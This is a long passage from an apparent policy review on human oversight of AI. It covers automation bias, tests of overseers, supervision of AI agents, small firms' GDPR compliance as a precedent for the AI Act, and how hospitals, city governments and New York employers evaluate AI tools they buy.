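Knowledge of the field seems to help people catch an AI system's errors when they do their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias had all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that found bias had used online crowdworkers, often on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The set of studies is small, and the specialists may have been more motivated as well as more knowledgeable.

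Specialists are also prone to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Training may help too, but the evidence is weaker. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but it also selects them. The researchers did not assign the training at random and accept that they cannot prove it caused the difference.

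The clearest example of people catching such errors comes from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff who answered calls about possible child neglect or abuse and decided which reports to investigate. A tool gave them a risk score for each case, but some of the displayed scores were wrong. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, compared with around 30% of the other cases. They were using other information to identify high-risk cases that the tool had scored too low.

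These workers did not need to know how the tool calculated its scores. They had information about the case that did not come from the score, and they understood it. The agency's recruiter has the same advantage when she reads a whole CV, but not when she sees only a name and a ranking.

Good design can provide that kind of information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether debt claims met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. The assistant cited the case documents so that reviewers could check its answers. It raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by over 25%. Users made 62% fewer errors in judging the balance of the debt and 48% fewer in judging the debtor's address. A citation lets someone with no technical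 training check a claim in seconds, but only if a document can settle the claim; citing a line in a CV, for example, cannot show that a tool has ranked the applicant too low.

### Green's argument and the replies to it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-score recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green also doubted the usual remedies. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

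His more serious charge is that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. An agency can justify buying a doubtful tool because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Managers and suppliers choose the tool and its design, but front-line staff are blamed for the results despite having little control over either. The recruiter would be in this position if a rejected applicant sued and the owner pointed out that she could have overruled the ranking.

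Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain public approval. Officials who would trust a tool only if people often overrode it should improve the tool or stop using it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the evidence is mixed, since operators in some studies did catch errors, and tries to identify the conditions under which they can. Gaube and colleagues build on that work with practical questions, such as whether the overseer has the right information, can interpret it and can act. The agency's recruiter doesn't see the low-ranked CVs and so lacks the right information, but a random sample of them would partly fix that. Green's evidence does not rule out improvements of this kind.

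Corrêa (2025), in *Better Together*, offers a different justification for oversight, that it can create accountability by assigning responsibility to particular people. Green worries that the wrong people end up responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes the two cases by whether responsibility traces back to someone who understood the system and could influence it, as it should, so a manager who can do neither is responsible in name only.

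The AI Act may also place the duty to address automation bias on the wrong party. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. Its causes include motivation and the organisation of work, which the provider does not control. A provider can display a warning, but it cannot give a recruiter more than 20 seconds per CV. Even awareness may not be enough, as Gaudeul's results with warned participants showed.

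Green wants evidence that review works before an agency relies on it, and his critics want to find out what makes it work. These positions are closer than they first appear, since neither supports assuming that a reviewer is effective because she has a title, a training certificate and the ability to override the system.

### Why testing an overseer takes expertise

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking an overseer, such as a recruiter using an AI tool. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether she had been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether the tool had a stop button. A small agency could answer yes to every question without knowing whether she catches any errors. In an empirical test, she would use the tool for a set period while testers measured whether she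 detected its errors and overrode them correctly. The researchers think running this test would require people with experience of user studies, for example in psychology or human-computer interaction.

Suppose the agency's owner tests the recruiter on 250 rankings, 50 of them wrong. She catches 30 of the errors and wrongly overrides ten of the 200 correct rankings. Those rates, 60% and 5%, match the earlier example, so her ratio is again 12. But with a test of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 23. If the tool is normally wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 19, which lies inside that interval, so the owner still wouldn't know whether her review helps. He would need to run a larger test, and to know enough statistics to see that this one was too small.

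He would also need to know which rankings were wrong. Someone who plants a typing error in a table of emissions knows it is an error, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about who deserves an interview. Fairness is even harder to judge, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle to enforcement, since it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been.

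The test could also go out of date. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat it, for example after the supplier updates the system or the overseer leaves. Results from one setting may not apply to another, so a supplier could not test a few recruiters and vouch for all its customers' staff. Langer and colleagues expect this uncertainty to affect small businesses most, because they cannot afford a compliance department, and say it could discourage some from using AI. A deployer without technical expertise may therefore be unable to show that its overseers are effective, or to find out that they are not.

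### Overseeing agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing actions as it goes. The agency might use one to read CVs, email applicants with questions, reject some of them and book interviews for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of human oversight assume a system that gives a person an output to accept or reject. With an agent, the recruiter has to follow a sequence of actions, and she can't undo some of them, such as sending a rejection email.

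Small error rates also add up. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, about 39% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one. In practice, mistakes are often linked, because an agent may reuse a wrong fact in later steps. If it misreads an applicant's location, it might ask the wrong questions about travel and then reject her because of the answers. Each later step could look reasonable to a reviewer who had not seen the first.

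The recruiter could approve every action, but that would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. She could watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, but she would have to tell harmful actions from unusual ones as the agent works. Or she could check a sample of its actions afterwards, which takes less time but means she finds harm late. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several models or agents interact.

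Many organisations limit the problem by supervising agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from the accuracy figures.

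The agency's most practical protection is probably to restrict what the agent may do alone. The owner could let it sort CVs and draft emails but require the recruiter to send every rejection, which needs no technical knowledge beyond finding the right setting. The recruiter would then have 540 rejections to approve for the warehouse jobs, and would again have to decide how many of those CVs to read.

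## How small organisations complied with the GDPR

The recruitment agency had legal duties over its applicants' data long before it had any over AI. Since 2018, the GDPR has covered nearly every organisation in the EU that handles information about people, whatever its size. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, a role similar to a deployer's. A supplier that handles the data on its behalf, such as the company hosting the agency's applicant database, is a processor.

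Under the GDPR, a controller has to judge how much risk its use of data poses to people, take "appropriate" measures against that risk, and keep records showing that it has done so. It may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, call the law principles-based, meaning that each organisation has to work out what its general principles require in practice. The AI Act takes a similar approach when it requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". The GDPR is therefore the nearest precedent for the AI Act's demands on small deployers, and researchers have had eight years to study it.

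After the warehouse recruitment, the agency needs a legal basis for holding 600 CVs, a notice telling applicants what it does with their CVs, a contract with the database company, and a date for deleting the 540 CVs it rejected. Many small firms could not do these tasks, even though the work does not require an engineer.

### What small firms could not do

For *Are we there yet?* (2018), Sirur, Nurse and Webb interviewed 12 people, most of them senior executives with long experience of security, around the time the law took effect. Large organisations, and small ones that specialised in security, found compliance laborious but achievable. Other small firms struggled to trace where personal data went in their systems and to work out what the law's general terms required. A security executive at a Fortune 500 company liked the word "appropriate" because it made a firm think about its risks,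 but some small firms found such wording unclear. They relied heavily on guidance from the UK regulator, which came late.

The researchers found many participants through their professional contacts, and acknowledge that the participants' organisations were probably better prepared than most. Judging by the job descriptions, only two of the 12 worked at small firms outside security and privacy, so the finding about ordinary small firms is based on very few people. One participant, from a large non-profit, expected SMEs to channel services through big companies "which they're certain have the money to comply". This was a prediction, but the same reasoning might lead the agency's owner to choose a large AI supplier.

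STAR II, an EU-funded project to help regulators and SMEs, reached more typical businesses. For their *Report on the SME experience of the GDPR*, Barnard-Wills, Cochrane and colleagues (2019) interviewed 22 business associations and 11 SMEs, in fields such as childcare, pharmacy and wine-growing. Between 52 and 60 firms also completed their online survey, which ran from December 2018 to June 2019. They concluded that small firms lacked capacity more than awareness. About half of the SMEs they interviewed had done nothing to prepare.

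Firms had trouble judging the risks of their own data use, deciding how long to keep data and knowing when they had done enough. Some could not tell whether they or their supplier was the data controller, and some found that the supplier had more power in contract negotiations. They wanted templates and step-by-step instructions. One interviewee said official guidance suited companies with specialists, not people "doing paperwork late at night at the kitchen table".

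The survey probably overstates how engaged small firms were with the GDPR, because firms that answer a questionnaire about it have usually thought about it already. In the survey, 57% of respondents had contacted their data protection regulator, compared with one in ten of the SMEs interviewed in person.

Regulators also had limited information about small firms. The *Report on DPA efforts to raise awareness among SMEs on the GDPR* (Cochrane, Barnard-Wills et al., 2019) drew on information from 18 data protection authorities, most of which had done no research on how much SMEs knew. The authorities learned about small firms mainly from those that contacted them. They thought small and large firms had much the same questions, but that large ones could afford professionals to answer them. SMEs preferred to take a few steps and be finished, but the law requires continuing attention. The researchers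 doubted that a bigger budget would give small firms the missing expertise, because the firms would also want the money for other priorities, such as marketing.

### The German surveys

Martin and von Grafenstein report that nearly 80% of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR six years after it took effect. The figure comes from a summer 2024 telephone survey of 605 firms with at least 20 employees, commissioned by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. According to Bitkom's *Datenschutz* (2024), 23% had implemented the law fully, 48% largely and 28% partly. Most of the firms without full implementation therefore said they had largely implemented it.

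The survey sample was representative of firms of that size, so the answers are good evidence of what managers believed. They are much weaker evidence of whether the firms obeyed the law, because nobody inspected them. Of the firms surveyed, 23% said they had fully implemented the law and 84% said that implementation is never complete, so at least 7% must have given both answers.

Firms also seem to change the standards by which they judge their own compliance. Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026) shows that the share of firms reporting full or substantial implementation fell from 67% in 2019 to 57% in 2020. Bitkom says this was probably because the EU's highest court had struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, which made firms reassess their position. Firms had presumably kept their procedures but become less sure that they were good enough.

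Bitkom campaigns for simpler data protection rules and publishes its reform proposals alongside its survey results. Respondents who want lighter rules have a reason to stress the burden, though they also have a reason not to admit breaking the law. The surveys exclude firms with fewer than 20 employees, which are the least likely to have a specialist.

*Making data protection practicable and legally certain* (2024), a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), covers about 4,900 firms, 46% of which had no more than 19 employees. Among these smallest firms, 75% said that GDPR compliance took great or extreme effort, compared with 80% of firms with more than 1,000 employees. But 24% of the smallest firms called the effort extreme, the highest share of any size group, compared with 20% of the largest. The chambers also lobby for business, and the question about effort does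 not measure what share of their income firms spend on compliance.

Among firms that saw legal problems in transferring data outside the EU, 88% told DIHK that they could hardly judge the level of protection in the other country. Those 88% made up about 41% of all firms surveyed. A small firm using an American cloud service was in roughly the same position as the agency with its AI supplier, because it was responsible for a choice it could not evaluate.

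Paperwork took the most effort. Bitkom's *Datenschutz in der deutschen Wirtschaft* (2026) surveyed 603 firms in 2025. Of these, 73% named documenting their data processing as a main source of work, and 54% named coordinating with outside service providers. The effort had grown over the previous year at 69% of firms and fallen at none.

This does not fully agree with CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), the French regulator's summary of a conference of economists and regulators, which describes compliance costs as mainly a one-time fixed cost. But a fixed cost can recur. In the 2024 survey, 80% of firms told Bitkom that introducing a new tool always set off new checks. Such a firm pays for checks each time it introduces a tool, even if it gains no customers.

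### Documents and practice

A firm can have all the right documents without changing how it uses data. One association told Barnard-Wills and colleagues that its members sometimes concentrated on their website's privacy policy, the only part of their compliance that a visitor to the site would see, and made no effort to examine the data they were processing.

Cookie consent notices are easier to check, because researchers can visit thousands of websites and record what each one does. Many sites get their notice from a consent management platform, a company that supplies the pop-up and stores visitors' choices. *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2020) estimated that use of these platforms doubled in the year to June 2019 and again in the year to June 2020. Use was most common among moderately popular sites, not the very biggest.

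Many sites that used a consent tool still did not comply. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 sites that used one of the five leading consent platforms, all among the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK. It tested three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and optional boxes had to start unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

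Ignorance may explain some of these failures, but many website owners also had a motive, because they earn money from advertising that depends on consent. In an experiment with 40 people, the same researchers found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Martin and von Grafenstein think that online data collection survived the GDPR partly because regulators tolerated such practices.

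Both studies ranked sites by popularity, which is only loosely related to an organisation's number of employees. A popular site can have a staff of five, but a local childcare centre's site is unlikely to be among the top 10,000. The results show that a bought tool often fails to deliver compliance, and small organisations are less able to notice when it does. The agency could likewise fail to notice that a supplier has delivered a screening tool with its bias warning switched off or set to trigger only in extreme cases.

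### Outsourced data protection officers

The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator. These organisations include public bodies, and those whose main activities involve monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. The officer can be an outside contractor, so a small firm can buy a few hours of expertise a month instead of taking on an employee.

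Few small firms had their own data protection officer. Hardly any of the associations in the STAR II study assumed that their members would have one, though some of the SMEs interviewed had outsourced data protection work. According to Cochrane and colleagues, whether to appoint an officer was one of the SME questions that regulators mentioned most often.

Small organisations struggled to find good advisers. The head of a privacy consultancy told Sirur and colleagues that people were calling themselves experts after a course of a couple of days and giving wrong advice. The associations in the STAR II study complained of high fees and of consultants so cautious that they created unnecessary work. A firm that cannot judge its own compliance will struggle to judge a consultant's advice about it, and a deployer that hires an AI auditor will have the same problem.

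German firms nevertheless seem to find appointing a data protection officer less of a burden than the paperwork. It ranked last among the ten burdens in Bitkom's 2025 survey, at 25%. A third of firms wanted to abolish the duty to appoint an officer, while 76% wanted less documentation. But 25% said they did not involve their officer enough. That may be a greater risk with a contractor, who will not hear about a new tool unless someone mentions it. Bitkom did not separate outside officers from employees, and none of these surveys tested whether firms with an outsourced officer complied better than firms without one.

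### Codes of conduct and certificates

The GDPR offers two ways to make its general terms more concrete. The first is for an industry association to write a code of conduct for its sector and submit it to a regulator for approval. A code for recruiters might require agencies to delete rejected CVs after six months, so that no agency would have to decide for itself how long is "necessary". The second is for an organisation to have an approved body certify a particular use of data.

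The GDPR tells regulators to take the needs of SMEs into account in codes of conduct and certification schemes, but few organisations have used either. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024), the European Commission called for codes of conduct and practical tools such as forms in its 2020 review of the law. The Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) relayed complaints that codes were long delayed because regulators were discussing the same issues while writing guidelines. Businesses said that certification was not widely used because developing a scheme was slow and complex.

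Martin and von Grafenstein blame the regulators for making the procedures so complicated. The Commission asked regulators to set clear timelines for approval and to encourage codes more actively. EU Cloud CoC, which runs a code for cloud providers and so has an interest in faster approval, welcomed these requests in *Echoes of Synergy*. Weak incentives may also have played a part, since a small firm would have to pay for a certificate that does not reduce its legal responsibility.

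Trade associations informally provided some of the help that small organisations lacked. Half of the 22 associations in the STAR II study offered guidance or training, usually only to members, and some supplied templates for privacy notices and supplier contracts. Survey respondents named trade associations more often than any other source of guidance except regulators. Four of the other associations had stopped offering training, for reasons including falling demand and members' unwillingness to pay.

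### What carries over to AI

A small deployer of AI will face several of these difficulties again. The agency will have to decide what "necessary competence" means, just as it had to decide what "appropriate" security meant. The technical standards for the AI Act are late, as the UK regulator's guidance was in 2018. The agency may also write an oversight policy without looking at what its tool does, much as other firms produced privacy policies. However, the AI Act's heavier duties apply to fewer organisations. A bakery with a customer mailing list has to comply with the GDPR, but it has no duties under Article 26 unless it uses a high-risk system.

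Overseeing a screening tool differs from complying with the GDPR mainly in the work required. The agency can inventory its data by asking each employee where they keep CVs and then looking in those places. This takes patience but no statistics, and the inventory stays accurate until the agency changes something. A screening tool's behaviour can change without any action by the agency, because the supplier updates the model or a different kind of applicant starts to apply. The tool could then begin rejecting twice as many good applicants even if all the agency's records were correct.

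Small firms tend to treat compliance as a single project, even though the GDPR imposes continuing duties such as keeping data secure. This habit does more damage when they must check an AI tool that keeps changing. An outside officer who visits every six months can find an outdated data inventory and correct it in an afternoon. But if the agency handled ten recruitment rounds like the warehouse one between visits, a faulty tool would rank 6,000 people before the officer saw it.

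## How hospitals, public bodies and employers check the AI they buy

American hospitals provide the best figures on how buyers check AI, because they have answered questions about it in a national survey since 2023. Evidence on city governments comes mostly from interviews, and evidence on employers from searches of their websites. Small businesses and schools have answered surveys about AI policies and training, but those surveys provide little evidence on whether anyone tests the tools.

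### Hospitals

A hospital's predictive model scores each patient's risk of an event such as sepsis or a missed appointment. A model that worked well on the patients it was trained on may work badly on others, so researchers recommend testing it on the hospital's own patients (local evaluation). A technician might run the model on last year's 5,000 admissions and compare its scores with what happened to those patients. To look for bias, she would repeat the comparison for separate groups, such as patients of different races.

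Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*).

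Some of the other 56% had also tested models for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the same survey for the US government, found that 44% had tested all or most of their models and another 29% had tested some or a few. It also includes answers from 2,080 hospitals for 2024. The table shows the share of hospitals using predictive models that had tested all or most of them.

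| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading records supplier | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other records suppliers | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

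Testing predictive models for accuracy and bias became more common among hospitals that belong to a larger system and hardly changed among independent ones. The gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy and from 16 to 31 for bias. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so the small changes among them could be due to chance, but the 35-point gap could not. The gap between small and large hospitals was only nine points for each kind of test. A small hospital therefore seems to be at much less of a disadvantage if it belongs to a system.

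The wording of the survey may explain part of this. Hospitals were asked what share of models had been evaluated using data from "your hospital or health system". A 20-bed hospital could truthfully answer "all" if a team at head office had tested every model on patients from the whole system. Membership would give the small hospital the benefit of experts it could not afford alone, but their tests would not show that the models worked on its own patients, who might be older and poorer than those in the system's city hospitals.

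Testing was also more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). A hospital that can build a model has the staff and data to test one, so this correlation does not show that buying a model makes a hospital careless. Hospitals usually buy their models, however. In 2023, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models had at least one from the supplier of their electronic health records, the software that stores patients' notes and results.

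Customers of the leading records supplier tested more than other hospitals did. The supplier may make testing easier, or hospitals with more money and staff may be more likely to buy from it. Chang and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

Many hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models. In a 2024 survey, 82% said they had tested at least some for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that had tested none. When asked about testing for bias, 21% did not know. Chief executives received the survey and were asked to pass it to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested, the doctors using the scores probably don't either.

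All these figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and about half the hospitals the association approached in 2024 did not respond. Nobody checked the quality of the tests, so a hospital that compared scores with outcomes for 40 patients and one that did so for 40,000 could both say they had tested their AI.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of three checks each hospital did in 2024: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after the model was in use. Among 1,752 hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of them for most of their models. Relatively few hospitals did only one or two, so those that set up a process for checking models seem to use it for all three checks.

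Of the hospitals that did none of the three checks widely, 28% already used generative AI, which writes text such as summaries and draft messages, within their records system. Among those that did all three, 40% used it and another 40% planned to start within a year. After adjusting for other differences, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with thorough checks were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. Thorough checking may slow adoption a little, though the survey cannot show why these hospitals waited.

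Generative AI then spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. Use of generative AI built into the records system, the only kind the 2024 survey counted, rose from 31.5% to 61% in a year. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, lagged in predictive AI but not significantly in generative AI once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

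Richwine and colleagues studied the adoption of AI tools and did not report how hospitals tested them. Checking an AI scribe differs from checking a risk score because there is no single correct note to compare its output with. A doctor with no technical training could check a note by listening to a recording of the consultation and marking what the note left out or invented. This would take perhaps 20 minutes per consultation, so the hospital would have to set aside time for the doctor to do it.

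Another survey suggests that small hospitals plan to spend a smaller share of their budgets on checking AI. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025) reports the market research company's own poll of 182 hospital leaders. Only 22% were highly confident that they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. Organisations with one or two hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their 2026 budget for IT, quality and safety on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at the largest organisations, according to HIT Consultant. In the smallest group, 54% had low confidence that they could pass an audit.

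The leaders' most common complaint was suppliers' lack of transparency, which 41% named as a barrier to audits, according to HIT Consultant. Advisory Board (2025) reports that 80% found it difficult to verify suppliers' claims about AI without formal governance, though that wording makes agreement more likely. The poll is much smaller than the national survey and measures confidence, so it is better evidence of what hospital leaders worry about than of what their hospitals do.

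### City governments

City governments usually buy AI under rules written for other purchases. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI, and all seven had already bought some, for uses including policing, communicating with residents and helping officials make decisions.

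Cities often did not review cheap or free tools, because staff can make purchases below a set cost without the usual checks. If the threshold were $10,000, a $50,000 order for office chairs would go through a formal process, while a social worker could start using a free chatbot to summarise reports of child neglect without any review. The thresholds make sense for protecting the city's money, but a tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do to residents.

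Some of the cities had added questions about AI to their purchasing process, but employees still described three problems: suppliers knew far more about the products than the city did, the city had little leverage to demand more, and it was unclear who should monitor a system after the purchase. More expertise would not necessarily give a city more leverage, because it might know exactly which test results it wants and still be too small a customer to get them.

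The interviews probably give too favourable a picture of local government, because the researchers found cities through professional contacts and the sample leaned towards large ones. Only three of the 19 employees worked in cities with fewer than 200,000 people, and a town of 8,000 may have no privacy officer or IT manager to interview.

American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to deal with suppliers collectively. The coalition wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, testing, performance and governance. It also publishes a register of completed forms. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that more than 300 public bodies use the form. They examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

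The answers often lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that a buyer would need. Governments wanted the form to help them assess risk, but many suppliers treated it as marketing or a low-risk formality. Suppliers held information back because they feared lawsuits and competitors, were unsure how readers would interpret their answers, and gained little from saying more. A public register probably adds to these fears, because rivals as well as customers can read a supplier's admission that its tool works poorly for some residents.

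The coalition mainly checks whether a supplier has answered every question, and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues used two reviewers with expertise in AI governance for their own assessment, because purchasing staff may lack the knowledge to assess suppliers' claims. A small town that downloads a FactSheet has no such reviewer. The researchers still think a FactSheet can help start a conversation with a supplier, provided the buyer follows it with a demonstration, a trial or an outside evaluation.

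Earlier research found similar refusals and gaps. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests to 42 American agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about the systems they used, such as which data the supplier had trained them on and which facts about a person affected the result. Even an agency's own data scientist could not have checked whether a system relied on a bad input if nobody could tell her what the inputs were.

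*Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025) reviewed 41 documents and concluded that the EU AI Act gives deployers duties without comparable access to a system's design and training data. The review focuses particularly on municipalities and SMEs, but it collected no new data on what they do.

Interviews in Ireland and the UK suggest that having technical staff is not enough for an organisation to check the AI it buys. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals, most of them in technology jobs and 12 of them at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Ten said they had to have "blind faith" that third parties were complying with the rules. Four of those ten worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security, so they could presumably have understood a supplier's technical answers.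 Six of the 15 cited a lack of time or resources for testing and reducing bias.

### Employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, and this gives researchers an unusual way to study employers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

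Investigators found audit reports for fewer than 5% of the employers, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools. Others may use tools outside the law's narrow definition, for example because another criterion counts for more than the tool's output. The investigators may also have missed some reports, although an applicant would have had the same trouble finding them.

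The compliance rate cannot be calculated because the number of employers the law covered is unknown. If 30 of the 391 used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 60% complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or did not need an audit.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. If the recruitment agency operated in New York, its owner could reason that the recruiter reads the top 60 CVs and gives them more weight than the ranking. He would then not commission an audit, even though the ranking alone had eliminated the other 540 applicants. An employer that expects a bad result has a particular reason to interpret the law this way, because it would be paying for an audit that made the problem public.

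In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Operators on the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The low number of complaints is also weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool ranked them.

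The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These were only potential because the auditors, like the students, often could not tell from outside how a company used its tool. But the difference suggests that the department was missing problems that a more careful reader could see.

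### Small businesses and schools

The surveys of small businesses mostly cover policies. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to small and medium-sized businesses. Among businesses already engaged with AI, 67% had built at least one AI tool that they used regularly. Only 36% had a formal process for reviewing such tools, while 41% said they reviewed them consistently but wrote nothing down. In the previous six months, 35% had discovered unapproved AI.

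Pax8 has a commercial interest in businesses buying AI and help with managing it. Its sample leaves out businesses that have not engaged with AI, and many of those it includes had built tools themselves, perhaps by connecting a chatbot to their email. They may be more technically confident than the recruitment agency, which bought a finished product. A review can be good even if it is undocumented. If the agency's recruiter read 30 rejected CVs every Friday, she might find more faults than a firm with a ten-page policy, but she would struggle to prove it to a regulator, and the checks might stop when she left.

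Unapproved tools are harder to deal with because owners cannot arrange checks on software they don't know about. The 35% counts only businesses that found such tools. A business that never looked would answer no, so the true share could be higher.

AI training for teachers in American schools has grown quickly but unevenly. *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND survey of school district leaders, found that 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The share was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. Most of this training is about using AI in lessons, so a trained teacher may still be unable to tell whether an essay-marking tool gives lower marks to pupils who learned English late. A school could check this by having two teachers mark 50 essays without seeing the tool's marks, which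 would take several hours but no programming.

### Faults that staff noticed

Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded that a scheduling tool that came with their records software could harm patients. The tool predicted which patients would miss appointments and double-booked their slots. If both patients turned up, each would get less time with the clinician. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the predictions used personal characteristics including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The health system chose to offer flexible appointment times, video consultations and help with transport or childcare.

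This university health system has plenty of technical staff, but finding the fault did not take much technical knowledge. Someone had to know which characteristics the tool used, what the clinic did with its predictions, and which patients tend to miss appointments. A receptionist at a small clinic could have reached the same conclusion if she had seen the list of inputs. Without it, she might have noticed only that some patients kept getting rushed appointments.

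A smaller organisation caught a consent problem before it started using its tool. North Country Hospital, a rural critical access hospital, was considering an ambient scribe in early 2025 when its physicians asked whether patients needed to consent. The physicians made the comparison with human scribes, since they already asked patients' permission before bringing one into the room. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (2026), an American Hospital Association article sponsored by Symphonic Healthcare, tells this story and presents the hospital as a model for others.

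The physicians had found a gap in how the hospital planned to use the scribe. Their question did not test whether its notes were accurate, and they needed no technical training to ask it. The same approach could help the recruitment agency's owner, who could ask what he would require of a new recruiter who rejected 540 people in an afternoon. He would probably want to see her reasons for rejecting a few of them.

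### Lack of skill and other obstacles

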